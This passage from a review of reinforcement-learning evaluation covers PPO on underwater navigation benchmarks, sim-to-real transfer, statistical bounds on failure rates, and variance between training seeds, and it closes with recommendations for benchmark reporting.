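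The directly trained agents may also have had more collisions in new caves because they trained in less varied caves. The curriculum agents trained in three caves of different shapes, but Corsi and colleagues don't specify which caves the directly trained agents used. If they used only the last cave, they had less variety to learn from. The curriculum also changed the cave's shape and the current's strength together, so the results don't show which made the task harder.

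A better comparison would train two groups on the same three caves with identical rewards and schedules for the clip setting and learning rate. One group would follow the planned order, and the other would get a random cave in each episode. Any remaining difference in collisions would come from the order.

The work on hyperparameters is also more limited than the abstract suggests. Corsi and colleagues list "learnable hyperparameters" among their training techniques in the abstract. The main text describes a grid search over common settings, a comparison of clip values, and changes to the clip setting and learning rate between stages, but the agent didn't learn any of these settings.

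### Steering without feedback

To show the effect of the current, Corsi and colleagues steered a vehicle through a cave by hand with the water forces switched off. They then had a second vehicle repeat the same actions in a current, and it hit the walls three times.

This result shows that a vehicle in a current needs feedback, which any reasonable controller would use. Suppose the current pushes a vehicle sideways by 0.1 metres per second. If the vehicle ignores its position, it will be 6 metres off course after a minute. If it removes 20% of its error each second, the error settles where the correction equals the drift:

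$$0.2\,e = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

PPO's policy receives new sensor readings at every step, so it can make such corrections. The replayed actions are therefore not evidence of a weakness in PPO.

Corsi and colleagues motivate the benchmark by saying that moving water can violate the Markov assumption, but no experiment measured how much it did. The vehicle's velocity and changing distance from the walls may provide much of the information it needs about the current.

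Researchers could test how much the missing information matters by comparing the original policy with one that also observes the local current and one that receives several recent observations. If observing the current greatly reduced collisions, the hidden current would be a major cause of them. If it made no difference, researchers could look for the cause in the reward or the training. Testing the original policy in the same cave with the current switched off would show how many collisions happen without it.

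### Swimming in a flow with a known good policy

Corsi and colleagues' benchmark has no reference policy to show how well a vehicle could do. Mecanna, Loisy and Eloy chose a simpler task for which they could derive one (*A critical assessment of reinforcement learning methods for microswimmer navigation*, 2025). A tiny swimmer has to travel as far upwards as possible while a flow carries it along. It swims at a constant speed, about half the typical speed of the flow, and controls only its direction. It can sense how the flow's velocity varies around it, but not the velocity itself.

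Their reference is called the surfing policy. If the matrix $G$ contains the local changes in flow velocity and $\hat z$ points upwards, the swimmer heads in the direction of

$$\lambda = e^{\tau G}\,\hat z$$

The parameter $\tau$ reflects how long local changes in velocity last from the swimmer's point of view. With $\tau = 0$, the swimmer always heads straight up. In turbulence, the best value was 0.23. At that value, if the upward flow gets faster to the right at a rate of 2 and nothing else varies, the swimmer heads 0.46 units to the right for every unit up, about 25 degrees from vertical. It gives up 9% of its own upward speed to reach water that carries it up faster.

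Mecanna and colleagues trained PPO, A2C and Q-learning with ten seeds each for a million episodes. They used three simulated flows: a regular grid of vortices, a steady three-dimensional flow with chaotic regions, and two-dimensional turbulence that changes over time. For the turbulence, they trained on 80% of the simulated period and tested on the rest. The table gives the distance travelled, scaled so that a swimmer that always heads straight up scores 1.

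| Flow | PPO | A2C | Q-learning | Surfing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular vortices | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Steady chaotic flow | 2.35 | 2.32 | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| Turbulence | 1.51 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.51 |

In turbulence, PPO matched the surfing policy without being given its formula, and learned to swim in a similar way. A better policy may still exist there, because the surfing policy is an approximation and PPO beat it by 9% in the vortices and 13% in the chaotic flow.

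These scores come from the best agent of each type, chosen at its best point in training. This choice makes little difference for PPO, because its ten runs were very similar. For Q-learning in turbulence, one lucky run did better than all the others, so a typical agent would score lower than the score in the table.

PPO's advantage over A2C comes from more than clipping. Mecanna and colleagues used identical networks for both, but their PPO also rescaled its observations and advantages, collected experience from parallel environments, and used higher learning rates. They tuned every method by hand and found that performance depended heavily on some settings. The comparison is therefore evidence for a carefully built and tuned PPO, which may do much better than a default version.

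PPO did well even though the swimmer had no memory and couldn't observe most of the flow. PPO can succeed despite hidden state if the current observation contains the information that matters for the next action. This task is also more forgiving than cave navigation because there are no walls to hit and training directly rewards the distance that the test measures. The test turbulence was a new stretch of the same simulation, so the results don't show how well PPO would do in a stronger or different flow.

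### Following a pipeline in still water

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, October 2026) compared PPO with other learning methods and with conventional controllers. In the simulation, the BlueROV2 Heavy, an underwater vehicle with eight thrusters, had to follow an L-shaped pipeline about 10 metres long at a distance of 1.2 metres while avoiding rocks. The simulation includes drag and buoyancy but no current, so the task tests control in still water.

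Chin and colleagues built matching versions of the vehicle in a fast training model and in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. The scores below come from the fast model. Each controller completed 30 test episodes with slightly different rock positions. The error is the root-mean-square deviation from the target distance.

| Controller | How it works | Success rate | Error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
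| PPO | Learned policy | 100% | 0.146 |
| TRPO | PPO's predecessor, which directly limits the average change in the policy | 100% | 0.142 |
| DDPG | Learns action values | 63% | 0.375 |
| TD3 | A modified DDPG with two critics | 0% | 0.055 |
| PID | Reacts to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change | 100% | 0.215 |
| Feedback linearisation | Uses a model of the vehicle to cancel its known dynamics | 100% | 0.231 |
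| Model predictive control | Plans 20 steps ahead and replans at every step | 80% | 0.177 |

Three other conventional controllers also succeeded in every episode, with errors between 0.211 and 0.293 metres. PPO therefore followed the pipeline more closely than PID but was no more likely to finish. Chin and colleagues write that feedback linearisation matches or exceeds the accuracy of PPO and TRPO, but in their results feedback linearisation's error is 58% larger than PPO's.

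TD3 had the smallest error because it followed the straight first half of the pipeline very accurately, then stopped at the corner, and the calculation covered only the part of the route it completed. Accuracy is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate, just as the reward in Corsi and colleagues' caves needs a separate count of collisions.

The learning methods weren't trained equally. PPO and TRPO trained for 20 million steps and started on a short section of pipeline. TD3 trained for 9 million steps and DDPG for 3 million, both without this curriculum. Each method was trained only once. PPO's policy succeeded in all 30 episodes, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%, according to the formula Chin and colleagues used for their other confidence intervals. This range doesn't account for variation between training runs.

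During development, Chin and colleagues also found a fault in how the reward measured progress. A vehicle could cut diagonally across the bend and still get credit for following the pipeline. In one episode it got credit for 9.31 of the 10 metres, although it never came within 1.86 metres of the corner. They corrected this by requiring the vehicle to approach the corner before it could earn progress on the next section. The panels in Corsi and colleagues' caves similarly help measure progress along the intended route.

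A current could change the ranking. PID adds up past errors, so it can gradually build up enough thrust to cancel a steady push. PPO's policy in this study has no memory, so it can't add up errors. It might settle slightly off course, as in the example with the 0.5-metre error, unless training taught it to correct very strongly.

### Learned policies on real vehicles

Corsi and colleagues, Mecanna and colleagues, and Chin and colleagues used no real vehicles. Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025) reviewed earlier work in *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* and found that tests in real water remain uncommon. They trained PPO and two other methods in simulation in less than two minutes to control a vehicle's position and orientation. They report that the frozen policies worked on a real vehicle, coped with external disturbances and outperformed model predictive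 control.

Other studies have tested vehicles in conditions closer to those of Corsi and colleagues' benchmark. In *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026), policies trained in simulation controlled a real surface vehicle that had to follow paths and hold its position in a river. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a surface vehicle for collecting floating waste attempted the same goals under 14 conditions, both in simulation and in the field. Such matched tests can show which disturbances the simulator represents badly.

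A cheaper intermediate step is to test a frozen policy in a second simulator. *AquaOrbit* (2026) did this with a policy that keeps an underwater vehicle circling a target. The policy completed all 20 circuits in a different physics engine, with the vehicle's stability and the water's damping set to the worst values from training. The test was demanding but stayed within the training range, and both simulators used the same equations for the vehicle's dynamics and thrusters, so they could share the same errors.

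*CORL-AUV* (Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of such errors. It compares PPO policies trained with three models of the drag on an underwater vehicle. One treats the vehicle as a box, another uses drag measured on the real vehicle along each axis separately, and the third is a neural network trained on detailed simulations of the water flow. On 15 stretches of a route in the ocean, the policy trained with the neural network had a 19% lower median tracking error and used 31% less control effort than the policy trained with the box model.

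The difference was much larger when Roche and colleagues attached 0.9 kilograms to the back of the 26-kilogram vehicle and tested it in a tank. The policy trained with the detailed drag model reached every waypoint, while the other two reached none of their 15. All three had trained with random variations in volume and balance wide enough to cover the added weight, so domain randomisation didn't make up for the less accurate drag models. The simulator had also wrongly predicted that the policy trained with measured drag would succeed on the real vehicle.

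Roche and colleagues trained only one policy per drag model for this test, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. The measured model was also at a disadvantage because the measurements mostly covered low speeds and didn't capture how motion along one axis affects drag along another. The policies that Tunçay and colleagues trained with the box model worked on a real vehicle, so a simple drag model can be good enough for some vehicles and tasks.

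## What can simulation benchmarks show about reliability?

Roche and colleagues' simulator predicted that a policy would succeed, but the policy failed on the real vehicle. Simulation still allows tests that would be impractical on real robots. A researcher can repeat the same change in friction thousands of times, let robots fall without breaking them, and vary one factor while keeping the others fixed.

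Speed is a large part of simulation's advantage. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated safety tasks that run on a graphics processor, at about 1 million steps per second on two of the three tasks timed. At that speed, 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about 30 seconds. A real robot that acts 50 times a second would need about a week of continuous operation, plus the time to pick it up after each fall.

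Simulation also makes it easy to test two policies under identical conditions. Wu (2024), in *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends such paired comparisons because they remove variation that affects both policies equally. Suppose each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 10 across caves, and the two policies' scores have a correlation of 0.8 because hard caves are hard for both. If the policies are tested in different caves, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100+100} = 14.1$. If they are tested in the same caves, it falls to $\sqrt{200 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 100} = 6.3$, so a fifth as many episodes give the same precision.

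Three uncertainties remain, and each requires a different kind of test. A policy that has succeeded in every episode so far may fail in the next one. A new training run with the same settings may produce a worse policy. And the real world may differ from the simulator.

### Failure rates from a limited number of episodes

Suppose a frozen policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

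$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3. After 100 episodes without a failure, the bound is 2.95%, so the policy could still fail in about 3 of every 100 episodes. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 episodes without a failure.

If the policy fails $k$ times, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $k$ or fewer failures falls to 5%.

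| Episodes | Bound with 0 failures | With 1 failure | With 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 7.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

According to *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), no tighter bound exists unless the calculation includes a random number. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses such a number to get a bound that is appreciably tighter in small samples. Both methods need only the counts, so an evaluator doesn't have to know how the policy works.

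This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose a vehicle completes 100 trips without a collision, but the test used only ten caves and the cave alone determines whether the vehicle crashes. The trips then amount to ten independent tests, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is 26% instead of 3%.

The bound also applies only to a fixed policy. An agent that keeps learning may have a different failure rate in every episode. To bound the chance that such an agent fails at some point in its lifetime, a researcher would have to run many complete lifetimes and count each as a single trial.

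### Conditions outside the test

A bound from one set of conditions says nothing about any other. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes in the tested conditions and in 40% of episodes in an untested condition that arises 5% of the time. Its true failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0295$$

or 2.95%, almost three times the tested rate. More episodes in the tested conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the 1%. If the designer knows how often the untested condition arises but nothing else about it, the policy might always fail there, so the overall rate could be as high as $0.0095 + 0.05 = 5.95\%$.

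Drawing test episodes at random from the conditions of actual use would solve this problem as long as each condition stayed equally common, but in a non-stationary environment their frequencies may change. If the rare condition became four times as common, the failure rate would rise to 8.8%, even with no change in the policy or its response to each condition.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between conditions. They trained a PPO policy to drive a simulated car to a series of goals, froze it, and ran 10,000 episodes in each of nine combinations of sensor noise and motor noise. Without noise, the policy never failed at the task, and the upper bound on its task failure rate was 0.04%. With random sensor errors scaled to 5% of each reading's range, it failed in 70% of episodes. Without sensor noise, motor noise of up to 10% caused no task failures, so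 a test with only motor noise would have made the policy look robust.

GS and colleagues adjusted their bounds for the number of conditions tested. Nine bounds at 90% confidence would have more than a 10% chance of at least one being wrong, so they limited each bound's chance of error to a ninth of that 10%. This roughly doubles the bound after 10,000 episodes without a failure, from 0.023% to 0.045%.

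Even "10% noise" doesn't fully specify a test condition, because the noise can follow different distributions. In another task, with 10% noise in both the sensors and the motors, PPO failed in 48% of episodes when the noise was normally distributed and in 32% when it was uniform. An episode counted as a failure if the robot either failed the task or exceeded its safety budget.

### Differences between training runs

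GS and colleagues trained each method only once, so their results apply to particular policies and not to PPO in general. The same is true of Grieco and colleagues' results from a real robot arm. Such results are enough for a company that wants to deploy one of those policies, but they don't show that PPO copes with sensor noise.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks to measure how much the results vary between runs. About 30% of the runs failed on one of the tasks, swinging up a pendulum.

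Averages over five or ten seeds are unreliable in such a case. Suppose 70% of runs succeed and score 800, while the rest fail and score 0, so the true average is 560. With five seeds, there is a 17% chance that every run succeeds and the average is 800. If two researchers each ran the method with five seeds, their averages would differ by at least 160 points 73% of the time. With ten seeds each, this would happen 46% of the time.

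The usual tools for this problem come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). One is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme runs from dominating a comparison, but it can hide failures. If 5 of 20 runs score 0 and the other 15 score 800, the interquartile mean is 800.

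The other tool is the bootstrap interval. From $n$ runs, a computer repeatedly draws $n$ scores at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean or interquartile mean. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For comparisons over several tasks, the stratified version draws separately within each task so that every task keeps its share. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for a single task need many more runs than intervals for the combined score. The bootstrap also can't represent a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample, so if all five pendulum runs happened to score 800, the interval would run from 800 to 800.

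*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a finding that several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games vanished or reversed once the analysis included uncertainty. It also reports that comparing averages of five runs gave false positives more than half the time. Small samples are only part of the cause, because anyone who simply picks the higher average will prefer a worthless modification about half the time, however many runs there are.

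A standard formula gives the number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$,

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to training runs for language models, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. In the pendulum example, the standard deviation is 367, so detecting a difference of 80 points would take about 330 seeds per method.

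The number of random seeds used varies widely between papers. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals from three seeds on one benchmark and five on another, while *Tape* (2026) uses 20. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten after measuring how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. The interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and then narrowed slowly. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to have similar results.

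Running more seeds narrows the interval for the average score towards zero width but doesn't reduce the spread between runs, so even an accurate interval doesn't show how bad the next run might be. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. Over 21 tasks, this share averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for Soft Actor-Critic. They ran PPO without parallel environments, so its results may vary less in the large-batch set-ups common in robotics.

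The lower end of this range is the most relevant to reliability, but estimating it takes many runs. Five runs have only a 23% chance of including one from the worst 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs, by the same calculation as for failure-free episodes.

### The same policies in simulation and on real robots

Running more episodes and seeds can't reveal an error that affects every simulated episode. Researchers can find such errors by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. Most recent comparisons use robot arms whose controllers learned mainly from demonstrations, so these comparisons provide evidence about simulators but little about PPO.

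Simulated success rates are often far from the real ones. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were lower than real ones. The error can also differ between methods in one study. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports that several methods with high simulated success did poorly on the real robot, while the method it proposes often did better on the robot than in its heavily randomised simulation. A designer therefore can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed number of points.

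Simulation has done better at ranking policies. *DREAM* put three policies in the right order on both of its tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 36. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real attempts but 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. For eight policies, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a real-world leaderboard, and agreement improved with more trials.

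How closely simulated results appear to match real ones depends partly on the measure used. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 78% and 20% of real attempts, and in 50%, 55% and 10% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, even though the simulator ranks the second-best policy first and underestimates the best policy's success rate by 30 percentage points. The correlation is high mostly because the third policy does much worse than the other two in both settings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly test whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order.

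Rank correlation measures how well the simulator's ordering of the policies matches the real one, and is only 0.5 in this example. But it counts a mix-up between 80% and 78% as heavily as one between 80% and 20%. The mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) describes, accounts for the size of the mistake. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. Here they are 2, 2 and 0 points, so the average is 1.3 points. Choosing the policy that the simulator ranks first would lower real success by only 2 points.

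Errors in the physics engine can also change the ranking. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compared five robot models in a widely used simulator before and after repairing how it handles contact between objects. The repair raised the rank correlation between simulator and real-robot results from 0.40 to 0.97. The model that ranked first in the original simulator ranked fourth on the real robot.

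This comparison is less conclusive than the correlations suggest. The top two models in the original simulator succeeded in 90 and 89 of 100 attempts, so chance could easily have reversed their order. On the robot, the top four models succeeded in 20 to 24 of 30 attempts, so their order is uncertain too. The researchers also retrained each model on real demonstrations before the robot test, so the policies in the two tests weren't identical.

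Simulation can fail to rank policies by how well they work on a real robot. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ranked 13 policies for a humanoid robot by how well the real robot stepped in place. The policies came from two training runs, mostly from stages when the reward had levelled off. The rank correlation with simulated performance was below 0.25, and the correlation with training reward was negative. The policies were probably similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank, but designers often have to choose between policies like these at the end of training.

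They also tested five policies on soft, slippery and uneven ground. The simulator had no such ground and pushed the robot's feet and ankles instead. The simulated and real rankings matched perfectly on a score that combined posture, joint movements and stability, but their correlation was −0.3 on a score for stability alone. Five policies are too few to distinguish −0.3 from no correlation, but the result shows that a simulator may predict one aspect of performance and not another.

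To remedy this, Khor and Weng rank policies by a pessimistic estimate, which assumes that the robot will spend more time in low-reward states than it did in simulation, up to a set limit. With the best limit, the correlation for the 13 policies rose to 0.55. However, they identified this limit only after the real tests, and they give no reliable way to choose it in advance.

In *Egocentric Station Holding of Robotic Fish in Unknown Turbulent Background Flow* (2026), a policy trained in simulation successfully controlled a real robotic fish without further training. In both simulation and a tank, the fish reached a target downstream within 5 seconds and one upstream in about 10, although the real flow was more turbulent. These travel times don't show how often the policy would fail.

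Similarly low success rates in simulation and real trials can be based on very few successes. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) reports that small drones succeeded at a ping-pong task in 0.78% of simulated attempts and 1.67% of real ones. One success in 128 simulated attempts and one in 60 real attempts would give these percentages.

Since real trials are expensive, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a few of them with many simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials with matching conditions, it succeeds 44 times in simulation (88%) and 35 times on the robot (70%). The simulator overestimated success by 18 points in the matched trials, so a simple corrected estimate is $90 - 18 = 72\%$. The correction helps only if simulated and real outcomes usually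 agree trial by trial; if they often disagree, the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the 50 real trials alone. In *SO-101 Bench*, the share of matched trials that agreed ranged from 56% to 91%.

### Benchmark designs that inflate scores

Many benchmarks change the environment at fixed intervals. In Slippery Ant, for example, a designer can tune the learning rate to suit the interval between changes in friction. A policy with memory could also learn to anticipate each change by counting steps. An experimenter could prevent this by having the change happen with the same small probability at every step, so that the time since the last change would not help predict the next one.

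If designers know the range of conditions in the test, they can train on all of it, and the score then doesn't show how the policy handles anything unforeseen. *Tape* tests agents on rules absent from training, but once a benchmark is public, later designers can adapt their methods to its hidden rules. Kirk and colleagues argue that relying purely on random level generators doesn't advance research on generalisation. If a random seed alone determines a level, researchers can't test how the policy handles wider gaps while everything else stays the same.

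A method that suits one benchmark may also do badly on other versions of the same task. Wu describes a comparison of six methods for controlling traffic lights. On a standard benchmark, a fixed timetable came fifth. On models of intersections in Salt Lake City, it came first, ahead of all the learning methods. A version of PPO fell from fourth to last.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set also inflates scores. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Suppose a researcher tests 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes each, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 80%. The best result will be about 87% on average, by chance. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its score on another. *Tape* instead averages the last three checkpoints of each run.

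Average return can hide rare failures, just as the reward in Corsi and colleagues' caves hardly reflected collisions. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 100, while a faster one earns 105 in 99% of episodes and −200 in the 1% when it crashes. The faster policy ranks first, with an average of 101.95. In tests without noise, GS and colleagues' PPO policy for the simulated car never failed the task, but it exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. This isn't surprising, since ordinary PPO wasn't trained to respect the budget, but reporting only task success would have omitted these violations.

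Statistical bounds on average return can also be too weak to use. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, PPO's average reward was 26, but the lower bound was −274. They used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin for $N$ episodes is

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible returns and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. With their settings the square root is 0.015, so a margin of 300 means that they allowed for returns spanning 20,000. Counting failures avoids this difficulty, because each episode counts as either 0 or 1.

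*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical. A success rate counts a robot that falls down the stairs the same as one that stops short of its goal.

### Comparing methods or certifying policies

Critics argue that benchmark results often don't support even claims about which method is better. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that misleading claims persist partly because rigorous comparisons often take too much computing time. They recommend running other kinds of experiments alongside benchmarks. Faster simulators reduce the computing problem for simple tasks. Tomilin and colleagues' full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate that an older benchmark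 would have needed close to a year. But faster simulation doesn't ensure that methods are tuned fairly. On one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, changing PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 moved three PPO-based methods ahead of a rival.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but defends familiar benchmarks, arguing that old Atari games remain useful because researchers understand them well. It recommends studying results game by game instead of combining them into one score. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that some simulation benchmarks are meant to compare learning methods on the same data, not to measure a robot's general competence.

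This defence is sound for controlled experiments. Grieco and colleagues prevented PPO from collapsing on Slippery Ant by keeping its actions widely spread. That result is evidence of what caused the collapse in this simulation, whether or not the simulated floor resembles a real one. The defence is weaker for someone choosing a method for a real robot, who also needs evidence that the ranking carries over to that robot. Even then, a ranking cannot establish that a policy is reliable enough to use, since the best of five methods may still fail in a tenth of its episodes.

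### What a test report should state

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty, safety violations, compute use, failure cases and robustness under changed conditions in addition to reward. If a policy will face a changing environment, researchers should also state which changes the tests covered. The table gives examples for an imaginary walking robot.

| What to state | Example |
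|---|---|
| What the test covers | One frozen policy, which the designers chose on separate episodes |
| Definition of failure | A fall, or any time above the speed limit |
| Conditions, and how often they should arise | Friction 0.4 to 1.0 on 95% of trips, 0.1 to 0.4 on 5% |
| Results for each condition | 3 failures in 1,000 trips at normal friction (95% bound 0.77%), 40 in 100 at low friction |
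| Timing of changes, and what the agent knows | Friction changes once per trip at a random moment, without notice |
| Training runs | 20 runs with the same settings, of which 6 failed to learn to walk |
| Choice of settings | 50 trials for each method, all at normal friction |
| Comparison with the real robot | In 50 matched trips, 44 successes in simulation and 35 on the robot |
| Untested conditions | Friction below 0.1, and damaged joints |

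Failures per trip aren't enough to measure the reliability of an agent that keeps learning, because its failure rate may rise sharply after each change and then fall again. Benchmark results should also include the reward before the change, the lowest reward after it, the time to recover and a separate count of failures during recovery. The number and length of complete training lifetimes should be reported too, since an agent that adapts to its first ten changes may not adapt to its hundredth.
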